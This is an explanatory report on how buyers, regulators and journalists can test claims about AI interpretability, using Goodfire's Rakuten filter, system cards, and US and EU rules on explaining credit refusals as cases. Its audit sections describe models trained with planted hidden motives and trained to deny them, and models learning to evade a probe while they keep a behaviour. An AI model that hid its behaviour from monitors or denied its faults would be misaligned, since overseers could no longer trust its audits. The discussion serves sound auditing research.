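Other people made the strongest claims about the essay. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that it might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history", and that alignment could now become a normal science. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, wrote that the day it was published might be among the most important in the history of deep learning. thezvi quotes one observer as saying that people outside interpretability were ecstatic, while researchers in the field, including Leo Gao, thought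 the essay was fine.

Cammarata's title and his phrase "good news" encouraged the belief that interpretability is solved, and few readers will get through 26,000 words to find the qualifications. But he wrote that the outlook "may be far better than we thought", which is a statement about future research. Hyperdimensional, one of the more hopeful commentators, wrote that interpretability was very far from solved, whereas Andreessen Horowitz had claimed that the work was finished.

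### A target for 2027

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a third kind of claim in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He acknowledged that people don't understand how their AI systems work, and set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Unlike the other two claims, this one has a deadline, so people will be able to tell whether it failed.

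Amodei's statement is hard to judge because he didn't define its terms. "Most model problems" could mean most of the problems that researchers plant in test models, or most of those that users eventually discover. The second is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many problems remain undiscovered. "By 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of the year.

In late 2026 the goal still looked distant. Even with a natural-language autoencoder, AI agents failed to find a planted motive in most audits. The tool that helped most on the altered versions of Llama didn't use the model's internals. Anthropic could still meet the goal if its methods improve quickly, or if it counts only the kinds of problem they already detect well.

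## How can a vendor's claim be checked?

Many product claims are as loosely defined as Amodei's target. Suppose a company offers the bank a tool that "makes your loan model explainable". A buyer, regulator or journalist could check that claim in six steps:

1. Restate the claim exactly. Write down which version of which model it covers, on which inputs, what the tool explains, and what people will decide with the explanation. Any model is "explainable" if a printout of its weights counts. A testable version would be: "When version 3 of the loan model refuses an application in English, the tool names a fact whose correction would reverse the refusal." A single refusal could then prove the tool wrong. Send the restatement to the vendor, who can correct it if it is unfair.
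2. Ask for coverage and faithfulness together, because a vendor can raise either by lowering the other. If the tool skips the hardest 40 per cent of refusals and is right about 95 per cent of the rest, it correctly explains only 57 per cent of all refusals (0.6 × 0.95), but the brochure can still say 95. Ask also what the vendor removed from the input or the model, what replaced it and how the results were averaged, since these choices can change the score.
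3. Ask for a null model and the best simple baseline. If the tool produces equally good explanations for a network with random weights, they aren't evidence of what the real one learned. The baseline should be the strongest cheap alternative, which may not be the one the vendor chose. For the loan model, that is probably editing the application and running the model again.
4. Ask about failures and how the vendor chose its examples. A tool that works a quarter of the time needs only about 40 attempts to produce ten good demonstrations. The bank should pick the test cases itself, at random, once the vendor can no longer change the tool. Even 50 correct explanations out of 50 would leave some doubt, because a tool that is wrong 6 per cent of the time has about a 4.5 per cent chance of doing that well (0.94⁵⁰).
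5. Ask who outside the company has had access. Find out whether they saw the weights or only the outputs, who paid them, and whether they could have published a bad result. A vendor's own staff can be honest and still overlook a test that would embarrass the product.
6. Ask what the explanation lets somebody predict or repair. If the tool blames the sentence about grandchildren, the vendor should predict in writing which refusals will change without it, and the bank should then run the model. If the vendor also offers a repair, check that it leaves other decisions alone.

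A vendor may have good reasons, such as customer privacy, to leave some questions about its claim unanswered, but the buyer should still treat those parts of the claim as unproven. A journalist with no access to the product can at least compare the advertising with the technical write-up, as a claim by Goodfire illustrates.

### Finding personal data for Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, runs AI agents that answer its customers' messages. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, published in October 2025, describes a filter that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses so that Rakuten can remove them before processing the messages further.

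The filter uses a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the model that writes the replies. A sparse autoencoder turns Llama's activations at one layer into features, and a classifier uses those features to label each token as one of the four kinds of data or none. Goodfire trained the classifier on invented messages for privacy reasons, then tested it on real ones.

The exact claim is that this probe finds four kinds of personal data in English and Japanese messages to Rakuten's agents, and that it generalizes better from synthetic to real messages than a probe on raw activations. The claim is about detection, not why Rakuten's main model gives any particular answer, so the first thing to check is the probe's accuracy.

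Goodfire emphasises recall, the share of the personal data that the filter finds, and counts matches in two ways. An exact match requires the filter to mark precisely the right tokens, while a partial match requires it to mark at least half of them as personal data of any kind. If the filter removed only "Elm Street, Leeds" from "14 Elm Street, Leeds", that would probably count as a partial match, but the house number would get through.

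The most striking figure in the write-up is 96 per cent, which is an F1 score. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the marked items that really are personal data:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A filter with an F1 of 96 per cent could have a recall anywhere from 92.3 to 100 per cent, so it might miss up to 77 of every 1,000 addresses. A company worried about leaks should therefore ask for the recall on real messages.

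Goodfire compared the probe with several alternatives:

| Alternative | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe on raw activations | Worse on real messages, but better in a test on English alone |
| Attention probes, a newer design | Worse on real messages |
| DeBERTa, a smaller language model trained for this task | Equal on exact matches and better on partial ones |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked to find the data by a prompt | F1 of 51%, against 96% for the probe |
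| Large models, asked by a prompt | Comparable accuracy, but 10 to 500 times the cost |

The scores of 51 and 96 per cent aren't a fair comparison, because the probe had learned from labelled examples and the prompted model had not. DeBERTa had also been trained for the task, so it is the fairest comparison, and the autoencoder didn't beat it. Goodfire acknowledges this and tells readers not to use its method in some contexts. Its argument for probes is that a company can add new ones to the same small model at little cost without disturbing the old ones.

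Goodfire's advertisement *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users* claims "best-in-class recall" and doesn't mention DeBERTa. It also gives the smallest cost saving as 15 times instead of 10. The recall claim may be defensible if the "class" includes only probes, but someone who read only the advertisement would think the autoencoder had beaten every alternative.

Earlier research is another reason to be careful about generalising from this result. Kantamneni and colleagues had found no consistent advantage for autoencoder features, and Goodfire was surprised to find one here. Goodfire suggests that the shift from invented to real messages may have been unusually large, and that its smaller dictionary or the Japanese text may also have helped. Notes on an interview with two Goodfire employees, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, list personal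 data among the tasks on which autoencoder features sometimes do worse than raw activations.

Outsiders can't repeat the most important test because Rakuten's messages are private, and everyone who wrote the write-up comes from one of the two companies. Goodfire also tried several classifiers for each kind of probe and kept the best. A buyer should ask whether it chose them using the same messages it later reported results on, because that would make the scores somewhat too high.

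Goodfire says that the features behind the filter are very interpretable, but it has published no evidence for this. Rakuten may not need that evidence, since a filter can be useful even if nobody knows how it works. The published evidence gives Rakuten a good reason to use the probe, but it doesn't show that the filter needed an autoencoder.

### The claim that networks are not black boxes

Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from September 2024, makes a much broader claim. It says recent research has shown that neural networks are not, as commonly assumed, black boxes "with internals we can neither understand nor control". The post launched a demo in which people could chat with a Llama model, see which features were active and change them.

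On the weak reading of this claim, a black box is something nobody understands at all, so one well-tested feature is enough to refute the assumption that networks are black boxes. On the strong reading, a black box is something whose answers people mostly can't explain, and even many more features wouldn't be enough. Goodfire goes on to say only that the components are "often human-understandable", which supports the weak reading, but a bank that wants to explain its refusals needs the strong reading to be true.

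The post covers one layer of one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with an autoencoder trained on chat conversations. It doesn't estimate what share of the model's answers the features explain. It defines a measure called fidelity, but its formula gives the share of loss that the autoencoder fails to recover, so a lower fidelity is better. An autoencoder that recovers 95 per cent of the loss would have a fidelity of 5 per cent. A buyer who saw "95 per cent fidelity" would need the definition to know whether the autoencoder was excellent or almost useless. The text of the post gives no fidelity value for Goodfire's own autoencoder.

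Another AI model, Claude, wrote the labels for the features. In the stricter of two tests, a language model received a label and four passages, and had to pick the passage that activated the labeled feature. The other three passages came from features with similar labels. This is harder than picking the right passage out of random text, but it tests only whether the label describes when the feature is active, not how the feature affects the answer.

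The post reports several failures of the method. Claude often labelled the most influential features poorly, because many of them were active on punctuation or special markers and Claude described those tokens instead of the information the features carried. Some features steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Suppressing a behaviour often required turning down several features at once. These limits are serious for a buyer, because the features that matter most to an answer may have the least reliable labels.

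The post doesn't compare the features with those of a random network, or steering with prompting the model, which later worked better than steering in AxBench.

At first, anyone could try the demo, which is more access than many vendors offer. But in February 2026, Goodfire added a note that it had deprecated the demo and its API, through which other programs could use the autoencoder. The note gives no reason, so the deprecation isn't evidence that the research was wrong, but readers can no longer count on the demo to check the claim. If the bank uses a vendor's tool to explain refusals, it should save the explanations, the test results and, if possible, the tool itself, in case an applicant sues after the vendor has withdrawn it.

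The bank should also ask which products the vendor still supports. *Goodfire Ember* (Balsam, Deng and colleagues, 2024) announced a broader platform, which Goodfire says the Rakuten team used to develop the filter.

Goodfire has been more cautious elsewhere. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, wrote in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* that "interpretability is not a solved science". He said people still need, among other things, tools that trace how a model reached a given answer, for uses such as financial decisions. A bank should give that statement more weight than the broad claim, because it describes exactly what the bank wants to buy.

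### "We looked inside and found no problem"

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, which describes the model and the tests they ran on it. The card might state that researchers examined the model's internals and found no sign of something such as a hidden objective. The bank can't check this claim the way it would check an explanation. If a vendor says that a feature caused a refusal, the bank can remove the feature and see whether the decision changes. When the claim is that nothing was found, there is nothing to remove, so the claim's reliability depends on how good the search was.

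To judge a clean result, readers need three numbers: how likely a problem was before the search, how often the search finds a problem that exists, and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose 20 per cent of models like this one have the problem, the search detects it 60 per cent of the time, and it raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of models without it. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

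| | Has the problem | Doesn't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search raises an alarm | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Search finds nothing | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 800 models with a clean result, 80 still have the problem. A clean result is therefore useful but not conclusive, since it lowers the risk from 20 to 10 per cent.

The remaining risk depends heavily on the detection rate. With the other two numbers unchanged, a 95 per cent detection rate would leave a risk of about 1.4 per cent. A rate of 15 per cent, roughly the best that audits with natural-language autoencoders achieved, would leave about 19 per cent, so the clean result would barely change the risk estimate.

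A second search helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two clean results would then reduce the risk to about 5 per cent. But if both searches use the same autoencoder, and it has no feature for the problem, both will miss the problem.

### Where a detection rate comes from

Researchers estimate detection rates by planting problems in models and counting how many the auditors find, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. To estimate the false-alarm rate, researchers also need to give auditors models without planted problems, without telling them which models are which. Even then, an apparent false alarm may be a real problem that nobody planted.

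Small tests give very uncertain detection rates. If auditors find six of ten problems, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 88 per cent. In the example above, the risk after a clean result could then be from about 3 to 17 per cent.

The rate may also be too optimistic, because planted problems can be easier to find than natural ones:

- Researchers often plant a problem with a short period of extra training on a narrow set of examples. This may leave a more concentrated trace than a fault that developed gradually from a huge mixture of data.
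- They plant problems that they can describe. Auditors from the same field are likely to think of similar ones, but a natural problem may be something nobody has a name for.
- The tool may fit the way they planted the problem, like the autoencoder trained on the invented documents about reward models.

Sheshadri and colleagues also got very different results depending on whether they planted the behaviour through documents or example conversations, so neither method is a safe guide to problems that arise naturally.

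Planted faults can also bias the results the other way, by being harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to deny the planted behaviours, whereas many natural faults aren't concealed. A developer could check for this bias by running its search on older versions of its models with faults that users discovered later, provided the auditors don't already know about those faults.

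Training can also make a search less reliable. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes the worry that penalising a model whenever a probe detects bad behaviour will teach the model to evade the probe while continuing the behaviour. Goodfire says it avoided this in its work on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The probe could still detect hallucinations in the model after training.

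That result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour and comes from Goodfire itself. Goodfire acknowledges the tension in using interpretability for both training and testing, and suggests using different techniques for each. Readers of a system card should therefore ask whether the developer also used the search tool in training. If it did, a detection rate measured on other models may no longer apply.

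A more informative system card would name the problem, the layers the researchers searched and the tool they used. It might add that the same search found 12 of 20 planted cases and wrongly flagged 2 of 20 clean models. Readers could then combine these rates with their own estimate of how common the problem is to calculate the remaining risk.

### Evidence for advertising

In the US, a company that advertises a tool for explaining AI needs evidence for its claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied that principle to Workado, which advertised its program for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to National Law Review's *Workado settles FTC over alleged misrepresentations AI accuracy*, the FTC said independent testing had found 53 per cent accuracy on general-purpose text.

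In the FTC's account, the cause was a mismatch between the training data and the advertised use. Workado claimed to have trained the model on a wide range of material, such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that it had learned to classify only academic writing. The FTC's final order forbids Workado from making claims about how well its AI detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time, and requires it to keep that evidence.

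The order binds only Workado, but it is a useful model for the bank. The bank could ask a vendor for the evidence the vendor had on the day it published a claim, and the contract could require the vendor to keep that evidence.

The FTC has narrowed its approach to AI since then but hasn't abandoned such cases. In December 2025, it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because the service wasn't illegal just because customers might use it to write fake reviews. But in August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. The firms had advertised an AI service that supposedly listened to people's conversations to target advertisements. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* explains that, according to the FTC, the service didn't listen to anyone and consisted of reselling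 email lists.

In July 2026, the FTC also proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems. According to Holland & Knight's summary, a wrong output isn't necessarily illegal, but a company could be deceiving its customers if it misrepresents how likely wrong outputs are. If the FTC applied the same reasoning to explanations, it could act against a vendor for hiding how often its tool gives false ones.

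The National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's own watchdog, draws a similar line between broad and narrow claims. Legal 500's *NAD’s AI-washing Cases Remind Advertisers To Qualify Performance Claims* (2026) describes the watchdog's September decision on Starkey, which advertised its AI hearing aid as giving "better hearing all around". In the study behind the claim, more than 40 per cent of people had no preference between hearing aids, which is above the watchdog's 20 per cent limit for an unqualified preference claim. The watchdog recommended that Starkey change or drop the claim, and Starkey agreed.

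The watchdog also said companies must carefully qualify claims based on emerging science and include any significant limitations. By that standard, Goodfire could advertise the results of its filter at Rakuten if it included the types of data and the comparison with DeBERTa. A claim that networks are no longer black boxes would need much more qualification.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Under a rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which effectively requires them to be faithful. A lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, and the comment gives the age of a car as an example.

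If the bank's model refused the applicant because she mentioned her grandchildren, a letter citing her debts would therefore break the rule, even if it sounded plausible. A vague letter would break it too. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the part of the rule under which citing internal policies or saying that an applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

But the rule requires much less than a full explanation. Lenders need not say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so they can write "length of residence" even though "too short a period of residence" would be more helpful. The rule sets no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. The interpretation also gives lenders some choice in how they pick the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues showed that this choice can determine which reasons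 the applicant is given.

CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists Circular 2022-03, the bureau's guidance on refusals by complex algorithms, as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The bureau withdrew a second circular on refusal notices at the same time, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). Neither withdrawal changed the rule, so a lender that uses a neural network must still give accurate reasons for a refusal. The National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

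An April 2026 change to the rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act affects the regulator more than the applicant. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* doesn't list the duty to give reasons among the main changes. But under the new rule, a practice that looks neutral no longer breaks the Act just because it harms a protected group. To break the Act, it must serve as a proxy that somebody designed or applied intending to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic.

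Suppose the loan network learned by itself to penalise letters about grandchildren, and so refused more older people. Interpretability tools might help the regulator prove that the network does this, but they wouldn't show that anyone at the bank intended it.

Some states require more. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to tell customers when they use AI in decisions that affect them, show them all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The state has adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A list of data doesn't tell an applicant which item caused her refusal, but it could show her that the bank had wrongly recorded a payment as late.

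### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

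The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The bank's printout of weights and activations would not meet this requirement, even though it is accurate. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. The bank could work this out by changing the application and rerunning the model.

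A company can't refuse to explain just because its model is a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A vendor that won't let outsiders examine its model could therefore cause legal trouble for the bank.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most of those that assess people's creditworthiness. The right applies if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They can do so even if a loan officer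 made the final decision, as long as the officer based it on the system's output.

The EU has postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Applicants may therefore be unable to rely on Article 86 before then, though they can already use the GDPR. Article 86 doesn't specify how to test whether an explanation is faithful. If the bank told the applicant that her debt ratio was the main element in its decision, she would still need someone to change the ratio and rerun the model to check.
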